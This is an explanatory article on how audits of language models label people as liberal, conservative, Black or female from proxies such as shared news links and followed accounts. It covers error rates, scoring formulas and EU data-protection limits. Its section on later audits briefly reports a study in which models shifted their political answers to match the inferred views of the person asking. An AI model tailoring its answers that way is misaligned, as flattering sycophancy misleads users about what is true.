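# How Audits of AI Models Assign People to Demographic and Ideological Groups

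## What these audits measure and why they need group labels

A group alignment audit tests how closely a language model's outputs match the views or tone of different groups of people, or how well the model treats those groups. Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. An audit might test whether a model answers questions about abortion more like American liberals or more like American conservatives, or whether it removes posts by Black users more often than similar posts by white users.

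*Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to expect some lean in a model's answers. It could come from the people who wrote the training text, the workers whose feedback shaped the answers, and possibly the developers' own decisions. A lean here means a statistical tendency, and whether it is unfair depends on what the model is for.

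To test a model for a lean, an auditor needs to know who is liberal, Black or a woman. Auditors rarely know this, so they use proxy labels, which are group labels assigned from indirect evidence such as a person's surname or the news links they share. The result of an audit can therefore be no better than its proxy labels, however carefully the auditor questions the model.

### An audit in three steps

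Most audits of opinion or tone follow the same steps. The auditor first labels each person in the data as a member of a group, then summarizes each group. The summary is usually a distribution, either the share of the group that gives each answer to a question or the average strength of each emotion in the group's posts. Finally, the auditor asks the model the same questions many times, summarizes its answers the same way, and computes an alignment score, usually between 0 and 1, that measures how close the model's distribution is to each group's. The people whose answers or texts represent a group in this comparison are its reference group.

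Suppose the question is whether shops should have required masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Among the people labelled liberal, 70% answer yes; among those labelled conservative, 30% do. The model answers yes in 60% of its runs. (The figures are invented.) One way to score this is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. To get it, average the model's distribution *P* and the group's distribution *G* into a midpoint *M*, measure how far each of them lies from *M*, and take the square root of the mean:

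$$S = 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i G_i \log_2\frac{G_i}{M_i}}$$

where *i* runs over the possible answers. Identical distributions score 1, and distributions with no answer in common score 0. Here the model scores 0.91 with liberals and 0.74 with conservatives, so the auditor would report a liberal lean. (The two groups of people score 0.66 with each other, which gives some sense of scale.) He and colleagues apply this kind of score to emotional and moral tone, and OpinionQA, a benchmark that puts American survey questions to models, follows the same routine with a different distance.

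The calculation assumes that the labels are correct. A score of 0.74 "with conservatives" is a score with the people labelled conservative, rightly or wrongly, and running the model another thousand times will not correct a labelling mistake.

Audits of treatment work a little differently, because there is no human distribution for the model to match. The auditor works out how often the model does something good or bad to members of each group and subtracts one rate from the other. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, a paper about lending and other yes-or-no decisions, write the gap as

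$$\delta = \mu(a) - \mu(b)$$

where μ(*a*) is the share of the advantaged group that gets the favourable outcome and μ(*b*) is the same share for the disadvantaged group. If a moderation model leaves up 95% of harmless posts by white authors and 92% of harmless posts by Black authors, the gap is 3 points. Moving a few authors from one column to the other changes both averages at once.

### Where the labels come in

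The mask example needed labels for the reference group, the people whose opinions or writing the auditor compares with the model's. An auditor can ask survey respondents about themselves, but usually can't ask the people who wrote old social media posts and must use a proxy instead.

Audits can also label the people who use a model, to test whether a chatbot gives fuller or more accurate answers to some users than to others. Auditors who work from real conversations have to guess who the users are from a display name, a dialect or a passing remark about a husband. These guesses can be wrong, since a user who mentions a husband may be a man. Other auditors write the conversations themselves and include a chosen cue, so they know which cue the model received. But a message signed "Lakisha" may not resemble what Black women actually send, so the experiment measures the effect of the name more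 reliably than it measures how the model treats those users.

When a model judges text, as in content moderation or essay marking, the group label describes the text's author. He et al. give the example of a comment that calls wearing a mask a personal choice, which a model aligned with conservatives would leave alone and one aligned with liberals might flag. To find out whether a moderation system removes more comments from one side, an auditor has to sort thousands of such comments by the author's ideology. Sorting them by content instead would count a liberal who dislikes mask rules as a conservative. The audit would then measure how the model treats opinions, which may be worth knowing but is different from how it treats people.

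Audits also examine the raters who judge a model's answers to train or evaluate it. If Republicans and Democrats disagree about which of two answers is fairer, a developer can detect this only by knowing each rater's party. Good labels should be easiest to get for raters, since whoever recruits them can ask them directly, as long as they do so before the work ends.

A single audit can need labels in two of these places. For example, testing whether raters judge posts from their own side more leniently requires a label for both the post's author and the rater. If each label is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, both labels are right for only 64% of the author-rater pairs.

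### The trait and the evidence for it

The trait is what the auditor wants to know about a person, such as party, ideology, race or gender. The evidence is what the auditor can observe. The two are easy to confuse, particularly in politics, where similar labels refer to different things. "Liberal" describes an ideology, which researchers usually measure by what people call themselves or by their positions on a set of issues. "Democrat" describes an attachment to a party, and "shares left-leaning news" describes a habit.

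Democrats, liberals, and people who share left-leaning news are overlapping but different groups. A retired teacher who has always voted Democratic, calls herself conservative, and posts only pictures of her grandchildren is a Democrat, but she is not a liberal or a sharer of left-leaning news. A graduate student who calls himself a liberal, identifies with neither party, and posts articles from left-leaning magazines is a liberal and a sharer, but not a Democrat. A Republican who posts left-leaning columns to complain about them is a sharer, but not a Democrat or a liberal. An auditor who samples sharers and reports on "liberals" would include the student and the Republican but miss the teacher.

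Including the Republican is a mistake whichever trait the auditor meant, but missing the teacher is a mistake only if the auditor meant party. Auditors who report an error rate therefore have to name the trait as well as the evidence. For example, a team that has checked its link-based labels against voter registration knows how often the labels are wrong about party, but rather little about how often they are wrong about ideology.

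The same distinction applies to race and gender. Researchers generally treat what people report about themselves as the trait, and treat a surname, address or dialect as evidence for it.

### Counting the errors

Suppose an auditor labels 1,000 social media users from the links they share, and then somehow learns the truth about every one of them.

| | Labelled liberal | Labelled conservative | No label | Total |
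|---|---|---|---|---|
| Really liberal | 240 | 20 | 340 | 600 |
| Really conservative | 60 | 80 | 260 | 400 |
| Total | 300 | 100 | 600 | 1,000 |

The base rate is a group's true share of the population, here 60% for liberals and 40% for conservatives. Coverage is the share of people who receive any label, here 400 of the 1,000, or 40%. Misclassification means giving a person the label of a group they do not belong to, which happens to 80 people in the table.

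Precision is the share of people with a label who really belong to that group. It is 80% for both liberals (240 of 300) and conservatives (80 of 100). Recall is the share of a group's real members who get its label. It is 40% for liberals (240 of 600) but 20% for conservatives (80 of 400). An auditor who counted labels would conclude that 25% of the labelled users were conservative, when the true share among all users is 40%.

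Precision also depends on the base rate. If the same method is used on a platform where only 200 of 1,000 users are conservative, and its error rates for each group stay the same, it finds 20% of the conservatives (40 people) and wrongly labels one liberal in 30 as conservative (about 27 people). Precision for the conservative label drops from 80% to 60%. This is a reason to be somewhat suspicious when an auditor borrows an accuracy figure from another platform or another year.

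Selection bias is error that arises because the people an auditor can label differ from the people the auditor cannot, and high precision does not prevent it. Suppose 60 of the 80 correctly labelled conservatives write angrily about a court ruling, compared with 120 of the other 320 conservatives. Even after removing every wrong label, the auditor would estimate that 75% of conservatives write angrily about the ruling, when the true figure is 180 of 400, or 45%.

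Some labelling methods produce a probability for each person, so the auditor has to decide how to handle doubtful cases. Chen and colleagues call any model that predicts a missing trait from other information a proxy model, and they describe the usual rule for turning its probabilities into labels. The auditor chooses a cut-off *q* of at least one half. A person gets label *a* if the probability of *a* is above *q*, and label *b* if the probability of *b* is above *q*. Everyone else gets no label and is dropped from the analysis. The result is a hard label, a single category that doesn't record the uncertainty. At a cut-off of 0.8, someone with an 81% probability of *a* and someone with a 99% probability both get label *a*. If the probabilities are sound, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 increases precision but labels fewer people. Those it removes have mixed evidence, and they may well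 differ from the rest in other ways.

### Why trusted labels are scarce

To fill in a table like the one above, an auditor must know the true group of at least some people. Auditors usually use a validation sample, a smaller set of people for whom they have both the proxy label and a trusted one, such as the person's own answer in a survey.

Group labels are hard to get partly because platforms and chatbot developers do not need a user's race or party to open an account, so they often do not ask. Text from the open web may come with nothing about its author beyond a username. Collecting labels later is also difficult. Chen and colleagues mention American health plans that could ask new members for their race and ethnicity but could not obtain the same information for existing members. Even when an auditor can send a questionnaire later, the people who reply may differ from those who do not.

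The law also limits the supply of group labels. In the United States, according to Chen and colleagues (2019), credit card and car loan companies had to show that they did not discriminate by race, but could only invite applicants to state their race voluntarily. In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids the processing of data that reveal political opinions, racial or ethnic origin and certain other traits (gender is not among them), unless an exception such as explicit consent or legally authorised research applies. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that the ban covers data that reveal a sensitive trait only indirectly, as Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains, so inferring the trait does not avoid the ban. In June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court applied Article 9 to statistical guesses. According to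 GRC Report's *Austrian High Court Upholds €13 Million GDPR Fine Over Political Profiling*, a company had calculated how likely each of about 2.2 million people was to be interested in a given party's election advertising, and had sold some of the results without consent. The court's headnote, Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *RS Vwgh 2026/6/24 Ro 2025/04/0007* (2026), records that the company never considered Article 9 because it had wrongly decided that the scores were not personal data. A reform of the GDPR is under discussion. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026), reported in October that the member states want to allow some use of sensitive data in training AI models, with safeguards, but talks cannot start until the European Parliament settles its own position.

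The EU's AI Act now lets companies process sensitive data for audits, but only where that is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This permission is in the new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026 and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The older rule covered only providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended it to other AI systems and models, and to the organisations that deploy them, on the ground that harmful bias can arise there too. Six conditions apply. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the task. The company must also put technical limits on re-use and apply state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation; control and document access; keep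 the data from other parties; delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends; and record why it needed them. For systems outside the high-risk class, the bias must also be likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It is far from clear that a liberal tone on mask mandates would qualify. The article does not oblige anyone to look for bias in those systems. The bar on access by other parties also appears to stop a company that relies on Article 4a from giving its labels to an outside auditor.

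## Labels from the news links people share

Many people who argue about politics online post links to news articles, and their choice of outlets gives some idea of their political leanings. With a list of news sites rated from left to right, a researcher can guess the ideology of thousands of users without asking them. An audit of 36 language models by He and colleagues used labels of this kind to compare the models' emotional tone with that of liberals and conservatives on Twitter (now X).

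### From links to labels

In *Political Partisanship and Anti-Science Attitudes in Online Discussions about Covid-19*, Rao, Morstatter and colleagues (2020) set out the labelling method that the audit later used. They started by rating web domains, the part of an address that identifies a site, such as cnn.com. Their lists came from Media Bias/Fact Check and AllSides, two websites that rate the politics of news outlets, and from NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation. They gave a value of −1 to more than 300 liberal domains, such as Democracy Now and the New Yorker, and +1 to more than 250 conservative ones, such as National Review and Newsmax.

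Next they collected the links that each user had posted in tweets about COVID-19 between January and May 2020, and averaged the values:

$$\delta_i = \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{d \in D_i} v_d$$

where *D*ᵢ is the set of rated domains that user *i* shared and *v* is the value of each domain. Someone who links to three liberal sites and one conservative site scores −0.5. Rao and colleagues dropped anyone who had shared fewer than three rated domains, since one or two links make a shaky average.

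The last step turns the score into a hard label. Rao and colleagues called the lowest 30% of scores liberal and the highest 30% conservative, and left out the middle. This gave rather lopsided cut-offs. So many users had shared nothing but conservative sites that the top 30% began at +1 itself, while the bottom 30% began at −0.33. The user with three liberal sites and one conservative site therefore counts as a liberal, but a user with three conservative sites and one liberal site gets no label at all. Taking a fixed 30% from each end also makes a person's label depend on who else is in the data. (He and colleagues describe a simpler rule for their audit: a user who shares more left-leaning domains is a liberal.)

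Most people share too few relevant links to be scored. Rao and colleagues began with 2.4 million users in the United States, of whom 169,000, or about 7%, had shared any domain on the political list. They also wanted to score users on science (health agencies and journals against conspiracy sites) and "moderacy" (moderate outlets against hardline ones). Only 18,700 users had enough links on all three dimensions, which Rao and colleagues put at 0.7% of the total. An auditor who needs only a political label could label more users than that, but at most 7%, because that figure includes people who shared a single link.

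The few users who remain may not be typical. More of the 18,700 users shared conservative domains than liberal ones. But He and colleagues used a longer run of the same tweet collection and counted more liberal tweets than conservative ones on all 26 of their pandemic topics. Researchers can train classifiers on the scored users to label everyone else, but the training data will then include any faults in the link labels.

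### Rating the outlet or rating its audience

This method requires someone to decide which outlets are liberal. Media Bias/Fact Check, AllSides and Ad Fontes Media publish their own ratings of outlets, and such editorial ratings agree fairly well. *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024), an audit of how models respond to users' plans involving various news sources, reports a correlation of 0.8 between the AllSides and Ad Fontes scores. It also notes that both companies use proprietary methods, which outsiders cannot fully reproduce.

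The alternative is to ignore what an outlet publishes and look at who shares it. Yang, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *DomainDemo*, did this for more than 129,000 domains. They began with 290 million Twitter accounts and searched for their owners in the American voter file, the public record of registered voters, in a version sold by the company TargetSmart. They accepted a match only if the name was the only one of its kind in the given city or state. This left a panel of just over 1.5 million users, whose links they tracked from May 2011 to April 2022. The score for a domain is

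$$P = \frac{\dfrac{c_R}{C_R} - \dfrac{c_D}{C_D}}{\dfrac{c_R}{C_R} + \dfrac{c_D}{C_D}}$$

where *c*ᴿ and *c*ᴰ are the numbers of Republicans and Democrats who shared the domain, and *C*ᴿ and *C*ᴰ are the numbers who shared any domain at all. A site that only Democrats share scores −1, and a site that only Republicans share scores +1. Dividing by *C*ᴿ and *C*ᴰ stops the larger party from pulling every site towards its own end. Suppose 13% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans have linked to a site. Its score is (0.10 − 0.13) / (0.10 + 0.13), or −0.13.

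cnn.com has almost exactly that score, −0.132. Democrats in the panel were only about 1.3 times as likely as Republicans to share it. But cnn.com is also on Rao and colleagues' hardline list, along with the right-wing broadcaster OANN. They made that list by combining their left and right lists, so CNN presumably came from the left one. If so, someone whose rated links all went to CNN would average −1 by the editorial list, the most liberal score possible, but −0.132 by the audience score, which would count as centrist under many cut-offs.

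I don't-know cases like this are common enough to show up in the overall figures.

Across the domains they have in common, DomainDemo's scores correlate at 0.92 to 0.94 with three other audience ratings, two of them from Facebook, but at only 0.77 with Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.74 with AllSides. The correlation with ratings by paid crowd workers is 0.49. Ratings of an outlet's audience and ratings of its coverage can differ without either being wrong, because an outlet can lean left in its coverage and still be so large that people of every party link to it. An auditor who reports on "liberals" should say which kind of rating the label is based on.

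Audience scores also depend on knowing the party of each person in the panel. TargetSmart's data have no party registration for 20 states, home to 42.7% of the panel, so Yang and colleagues used a proxy, TargetSmart's estimate of how likely each person is to vote Democratic. They counted people above 0.65 as Democrats and people below 0.35 as Republicans. Among people known to be registered as Democrats or Republicans, the estimate matched their registration 94% of the time.

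That figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because TargetSmart uses party registration as an input, so the test partly compares the estimate with itself. The test also covers only states that register voters by party, where the estimate isn't needed. Yang and colleagues cite better evidence from their earlier work, which found that the estimates match county election results. Scores based on registration alone also correlate at 0.92 with the main scores, so errors in the estimate probably have little effect on the ratings of large outlets.

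### The audit of 36 models

The audit by He and colleagues is out of date as a description of language models because the models it tested include GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. It is still worth examining in detail because it shows what an auditor can do with link labels and how much then depends on those labels.

The human data for the comparison came from two collections of tweets. One held 270 million tweets about COVID-19, posted by 2.1 million users in 2020 and 2021. The other held about 12 million tweets about abortion from January 2022 to January 2023, a period that includes the US Supreme Court's reversal of *Roe v. Wade*. He and colleagues labelled the users by the Media Bias/Fact Check ratings of the domains they shared. They sorted the tweets by keyword into five issues per collection, and then, with help from GPT-4, into 26 narrower topics for COVID-19 and 24 for abortion. They kept a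 topic only if each side had written at least 1,000 tweets on it, which by their counts removes two topics from each collection.

There were 323,600 liberal tweets and 77,570 conservative ones on mask mandates. Liberal tweets on women's reproductive rights outnumbered conservative ones by about 24 to 1, though conservatives wrote more than liberals on fetal rights.

Each model in the study by He and colleagues wrote 2,000 tweets per topic, using prompts drawn at random from ten wordings. The default prompts named only the topic. Others asked for a liberal or a conservative viewpoint, which the paper calls steering.

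Two classifiers then scored the tone of every tweet, whether human-written or machine-generated. SpanEmo detects 11 emotions, including anger, joy and optimism. It reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.71 on a standard test, and an average accuracy above 0.9 on a hand-labelled sample of the abortion tweets. DAMF detects appeals to five moral values (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) and their opposites. Its F1 score on a sample of the COVID-19 tweets was also 0.71.

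As in the mask example, the alignment score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, here averaged over the topics. For emotions, He and colleagues first adjusted both the model's and the human group's distributions for how close the emotions are. Joy and love have a proximity of 0.875, joy and anger 0.5, and joy and sadness 0, so a model's score falls only slightly if it expresses joy where people express love.

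The baseline for the models' scores was the score between the liberals and conservatives themselves. Nearly every model fell below this baseline with both groups, meaning its tone was further from either side than the two sides were from each other. GPT-3.5 did worse than some simpler models that had not been trained to follow instructions.

On COVID-19, all 36 models were closer to liberals by a statistically significant margin. On abortion, some models were slightly closer to liberals and others to conservatives, but the difference was not significant. Steering, which means prompting a model to imitate one of the groups, worked on most instruction-trained models but hardly at all on the rest. On COVID-19, it brought 8 of 12 instruction-trained models closer to the group they were imitating. But all of them stayed closer to liberals, by about the same margin as before, even when the prompt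 asked for a conservative tweet.

He and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the COVID-19 lean came from training text in which liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones, whereas the abortion debate is much older and both sides have written a great deal about it. Their results on mask mandates suggest that part of the distance between the models and Twitter users may instead come from the models' more cheerful tone. GPT-3.5 and a Llama 2 chat model expressed far less anger and disgust than people on Twitter, and far more optimism. Asking for a conservative tweet made the models more negative, which moved them closer to both liberals and conservatives. If the tweets labelled conservative were also the angrier ones, a cheerful model would score closer to liberals regardless of its politics.

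The baseline is demanding for the same reason. The liberals and conservatives were writing on one platform, in the same months, often about the same day's news, while the models were given only a topic name. The baseline also depends on the labels, since mislabeled people make the two groups look more alike.

He and colleagues argue that classifier errors have a limited effect on their results because they applied the same classifiers to both kinds of text. This holds if the classifiers make the same mistakes on both, which is doubtful when one kind is full of sarcasm and slang.

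### Later audits

The broader finding of a liberal lean does not depend on link labels. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports left-leaning answers from six later models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on three sets of political questions. For one set, the reference groups were survey respondents who leaned Democratic or Republican. The paper measured opinions rather than tone. But the models' answers moved to the right when the person asking appeared to be a conservative Republican. Models further to the left tended to move more, with a correlation of 0.80, though this is based on only six models.

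Link-based ratings are also used to audit the sources that AI search tools cite. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, examined about 366,000 citations by 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, collected from real conversations between March and May 2025. About 9% went to news sites, and DomainDemo had scores for the sites behind 98.6% of those. Yang classified sites scoring below −0.33 as left-leaning and sites scoring above +0.33 as right-leaning, and found a pronounced liberal lean in all the systems. Because the audit labels outlets rather than people, users who post no links are not a problem.

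The measured lean depends on what the scores mean. A score of −0.33 means that Democrats were about twice as likely as Republicans to share the site. By that standard cnn.com is in the centre, and an editorial list that put it on the left would make the lean larger. But wickedlocal.com, a local news site for the Boston area, scores −0.387 and is classed as left-leaning. Its readers are concentrated in Massachusetts, a heavily Democratic state, and a link to its report on a school budget would count as a left-leaning citation. Yang also cites earlier audits that found a left lean in Google's ordinary search results, so some of the lean may come from the search engines that these tools rely on.

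*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), an Icelandic audit, took its audience ratings from a national survey instead. It matched 153 citations of nine news outlets with survey data on who uses each outlet and what their politics are. The paper presents the result as exploratory and cautions that it describes an outlet's audience, not the slant of any one article.

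### Links shared in order to complain

The labelling method treats every link as a sign of approval. Suppose a Republican links to six conservative sites because she likes their articles and to four liberal ones because she dislikes theirs. Her score is (6 − 4) / 10, or +0.2, and Rao and colleagues' cut-offs would leave her without a label. If she instead linked to seven liberal sites to complain about them, the simpler rule in He and colleagues' audit would label her a liberal.

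Shivaram, Bilgic and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Online Criticism of Partisan News Media Using Weakly Supervised Learning*, tried to measure how often people tweet about a news outlet to criticise it. They gathered nearly 37 million tweets from 5,470 users and picked out those that mentioned or linked to one of 522 news sources. They then kept only tweets about strongly partisan outlets, leaving out plain retweets of an outlet and replies within longer threads. In a random sample of 300 of these tweets, about 10% criticised the outlet. The rate among all shared links is probably lower, since few people retweet an article without comment in order to attack it.

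The criticism isn't spread evenly, however. Among outlets on the left, CNN and MSNBC drew the most, and among those on the right, Fox News and OANN did. Strongly partisan users were the most likely to post it. When Shivaram and colleagues accounted for criticism, many users who had seemed to follow news from both sides turned out to be more partisan. Their method makes that result somewhat more likely, because they trained their classifier partly on a rule that if a user engages almost entirely with one side, a mention of an outlet on the other side is criticism. Still, the classifier agreed well with tweets they had labelled by hand (F1 score of 0.84), so the rule is unlikely to be the only cause of the pattern.

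An auditor can easily remove some of these links by leaving out quote tweets, in which a user reposts a tweet with a comment on top. *Curation Bubbles* (Green, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) leaves them out because earlier research had found that hostile sharing is concentrated there. DomainDemo includes them. It also counts each user once per domain, so a Republican who quoted CNN once to mock it counts as much as a Democrat who linked to it every morning. That may be one reason cnn.com looks so centrist, although Yang and colleagues say that counting shares instead of users gives very similar scores overall.

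### Outlets with more than one audience

Even an approving link can mislead, because the ratings describe whole outlets rather than the individual articles people share. Green and colleagues compared articles with outlets, using a voter-matched Twitter panel like DomainDemo's. They scored each user from −1 (most likely a Democrat) to +1 (least likely), then gave each article the average score of the users who shared it. Their main Twitter analysis covered about 370,000 political articles from 718 domains in 2017 and 2018.

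The *Wall Street Journal* articles that Republicans shared most heavily were largely conservative opinion pieces, while Democrats shared news reports that were bad for Republicans. The newspaper's centrist outlet score of −0.34 therefore poorly described what either group shared. Green and colleagues call the result a curation bubble, meaning a set of users who share politically consistent articles from many different outlets.

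To measure how common this was, they tested whether each article's audience differed from its outlet's by more than chance would explain, plus a margin of 0.1. The *New York Times* scored −0.59, and only 5% of its articles differed by that much. One of them, an editorial condemning the shooting of the Republican congressman Steve Scalise, scored +0.25. Mismatches were much more common at outlets with scores near zero, such as the *New York Post*. This makes sense, because an outlet can score near zero by publishing some articles for each side, but it can reach an extreme score only if one side shares nearly everything it publishes. Facebook data showed the same pattern.

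Article scores also matched the articles' content more closely than outlet scores did. When coders judged which party 1,000 articles would appeal to, their judgements correlated at 0.75 with the article scores and 0.55 with the outlet scores. The sample exaggerates the gap because Green and colleagues chose a disproportionate number of articles whose scores differed from their outlet's.

When Green and colleagues scored shared links by outlet, only 28% of the users whom the voter file marked as unlikely to be Democrats had an average score to the right of zero. Scoring by article raised this to 39.1%. An auditor who used this scale and labeled everyone right of zero a conservative would miss most of these users with either method.

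The scale does not correct for the larger number of Democrats sharing news on Twitter. The average share there scored −0.39, so the *Journal*, at −0.34, was slightly to the right of that average. DomainDemo's formula does correct for this, but Yang and colleagues warn that zero still does not mean politically neutral. Some of the improvement from article scores may be automatic, because a user's own share counts towards the article's score and an article needed only ten shares to qualify.

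Outside the United States, a single left–right scale may be the wrong way to classify news audiences. Gaisbauer, Pournaki and Ohme (2025), in *A political cartography of news sharing*, mapped how Twitter users shared articles from 26 German outlets in March 2023. On a left–right scale, the readers of the newspapers *Frankfurter Allgemeine* and *Welt* looked much alike. A second scale, for distrust of elites and the European Union, separated them. *Welt* had a sizeable following among users close to the far-right AfD, and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* did not. They also found the split between articles that Green and colleagues describe. Users in the centre and on the left shared a piece from the magazine *Focus* about low water in the Rhine, while a critical piece about the economy minister's heating law circulated mostly on the right.

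### Grouping people without rating outlets

One way to avoid the rating problem is to group users by the outlets they share. He, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reading Between the Tweets*, took 135,000 users who had tweeted about the 2020 American election and built a network connecting each user to the outlets they had shared, with stronger connections for more links. They then used the Louvain algorithm to divide the network into communities that have more connections inside them than chance would produce. The algorithm found 42 communities, and the 20 largest accounted for more than 99% of the tweets.

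Users labelled liberal posted only 5% of the tweets in the largest community, which shared Fox News, Breitbart and the *New York Post*. They posted 90% in the community centred on the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and 92% in CNN's, which fits the editorial view of CNN better than the audience score. Several smaller communities were mixed, including those around the news site Axios (49% liberal) and the business channel CNBC (30%). A plain liberal–conservative split would break up these mixed communities.

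The liberal percentages still came from Rao and colleagues' method, however, so the ratings returned by another door. They returned again when the team tested whether the communities had distinct opinions. The researchers trained a small language model, GPT-2, on each community's tweets, had it complete sentences about 30 politicians and social groups, and compared the sentiment with a national survey. The survey had no record of who belonged to which community. They therefore estimated each community's true opinion as

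$$s = r_L\,s_L + r_C\,s_C$$

where *r*ᴸ and *r*ᶜ are the liberal and conservative shares of its tweets, and *s*ᴸ and *s*ᶜ are the average ratings by liberals and conservatives in the survey. If liberals rate a politician at 80 and conservatives at 20, the Axios community should come out at about 49. This assumes that its members are ordinary liberals and ordinary conservatives in a certain proportion. The test can show that a model has picked up the proportion, but not that the community has views of its own, which was the reason for looking at communities in the first place.

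### Old ratings and fewer links

Ratings also go out of date. Yang's citations are from 2025, but the sharing data behind the scores end in April 2022. The voter file dates from October 2017, so the panel omits people who first registered to vote after that and may list people who have since changed party under their old one. Updating the scores would be difficult because researchers have lost most of their access to Twitter's data and the platform has changed a great deal.

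People's own scores may be steadier. Rao and colleagues followed 3,000 users through seven periods of about two weeks and found that the average change in political score fell from 0.09 to 0.02. But they used cumulative scores, which change less as a person shares more links, even if the person's recent choices are changing. The study also covered only 101 days.

The method works only where people post links. Shivaram and colleagues chose most of their users for engaging with the news, yet only 9.5% of those users' tweets mentioned or linked to any of the 522 sources. Users have less reason to post links on a platform built around video, or on one that shows posts with links to fewer people. Fewer people would then reach a minimum of three links, and those who did would be the keenest to share news.

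## Labels from the accounts people follow

Anyone could see which accounts a Twitter user followed, so researchers can use those choices to label people who read about politics without writing about it or posting links. This assumes that people mostly follow politicians they agree with. Sociologists call the tendency to connect with similar people homophily. In *Birds of the Same Feather Tweet Together*, Barberá (2015) expects homophily on Twitter because posts that challenge our views are unpleasant to read and each account we follow takes attention away from the others.

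People also follow politicians for other reasons. A reporter may follow the whole Senate, and a Democrat in Alabama may follow her two Republican senators because they represent her. In *Who Follows Whom?*, Quintana-Mathé, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied follows among 1.1 million Twitter accounts matched to American voter records. Living near someone was the best predictor of following them. Age and race mattered quite a lot, and party rather little. Barberá's assumption concerns follows of politicians rather than of other voters, so this finding doesn't refute it, but it is a good reason to look only at political accounts. An auditor who grouped people by everyone they follow might end up sorting them by where they live rather than by ideology.

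### Barberá's model

Barberá places users and politicians on the same left–right scale. The chance that user *i* follows politician *j* is

$$P(i \text{ follows } j) = \operatorname{logit}^{-1}\!\left(a_j + b_i - g\,(t_i - p_j)^2\right)$$

where logit⁻¹(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ), a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The user's position is *t*ᵢ and the politician's is *p*ⱼ, with liberals on the negative side. The greater the distance between them, the lower the chance of a follow, and *g* sets how much the distance counts. The other two terms deal with differences that have nothing to do with ideology. Some politicians are famous, which *a*ⱼ captures, and some users follow a lot of political accounts, which *b*ᵢ captures.

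For example, suppose two users, Ann and Ben, have the same interest in politics (*b* = 0.5), Ann's position is +0.5, Ben's is −1, and *g* is 1. A little-known Republican congressman has a position of +1 and a popularity of −1. For Ann, the sum in the brackets is −1 + 0.5 − 0.25 = −0.75, which gives a 32% chance that she follows him. For Ben, it is −1 + 0.5 − 4 = −4.5, which gives a 1.1% chance. For a Democratic president with a position of −1 and a popularity of 3, the chances are 78% for Ann and 97% for Ben.

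Following the congressman is strong evidence that a user is like Ann rather than Ben, since Ann is 29 times as likely to follow him. Following the president is hardly evidence at all, but not following him is more informative, because 22% of people like Ann don't follow him, compared with only 3% of people like Ben.

The researcher knows only who follows whom and has to estimate everything else from that. Barberá first placed the politicians, using 10,000 users who each followed at least ten political accounts, and then placed the remaining users one at a time. Each score has a margin of uncertainty, which is much wider for someone who follows three accounts than for someone who follows fifty.

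The scale has no natural zero. Shifting every position by the same amount, or swapping left and right, doesn't change how well the model fits. Barberá set zero at the average user in the sample. Most users in the American sample were liberal, so someone who scores zero is probably to the left of the country's political centre. An auditor who calls everyone above zero a conservative will therefore include some people who aren't.

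The choice of accounts also affects what the scale measures. Barberá's American list had 318 politicians, parties, news outlets and journalists, each with more than 5,000 followers. The method worked less well in some of the five European countries Barberá tried, possibly because politics there often has more than one main dimension. It gave Britain's Liberal Democrats almost the same position as the Conservatives, their coalition partners at the time, and placed the Dutch Party for Freedom closer to the centre than experts did.

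### Correspondence analysis

Barberá's estimation procedure is too slow to be practical with millions of users. In *Tweeting From Left to Right*, Barberá, Jost and colleagues (2015) used a faster method, correspondence analysis, to score 3.8 million people.

It starts from a table with a row for each user, a column for each political account, and a 1 wherever the user follows the account. For each cell, the researcher works out how many follows to expect from the row and column totals alone, and then how surprising the actual entry is:

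$$r_{ij} = \frac{y_{ij} - e_{ij}}{\sqrt{e_{ij}}}$$

where *y* is the entry (1 or 0) and *e* is the expected number. Suppose a user follows ten accounts and the president receives 5% of all follows in the table. The expected number is 0.5, so following the president gives a surprise of 0.7. If an obscure congressman receives 0.1% of all follows, the expected number is 0.01 and following him gives a surprise of 9.9. Dividing out the totals in this way does roughly the job that *a*ⱼ and *b*ᵢ do in the full model.

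The last step is singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique. It finds one score for each user and one for each account that together reproduce as much of the pattern of surprises as possible. Users who make similar unexpected choices get similar scores, and these correlate highly with scores from the slower model. A researcher can also keep a second set of scores for the remaining pattern. Gaisbauer and colleagues made their German map, with its separate scale for distrust of elites, by combining a correspondence analysis of follows with parties' known positions on political issues.

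### How often the scores are right

Barberá compared the scores with several outside records. For members of Congress, the scores correlate with voting records at 0.94 in the House and 0.95 in the Senate. Most of that correlation reflects the difference between the two parties. Within parties, the correlation is 0.61 for Democrats and 0.55 for Republicans, so the scores are less reliable for distinguishing moderate Republicans from hardliners.

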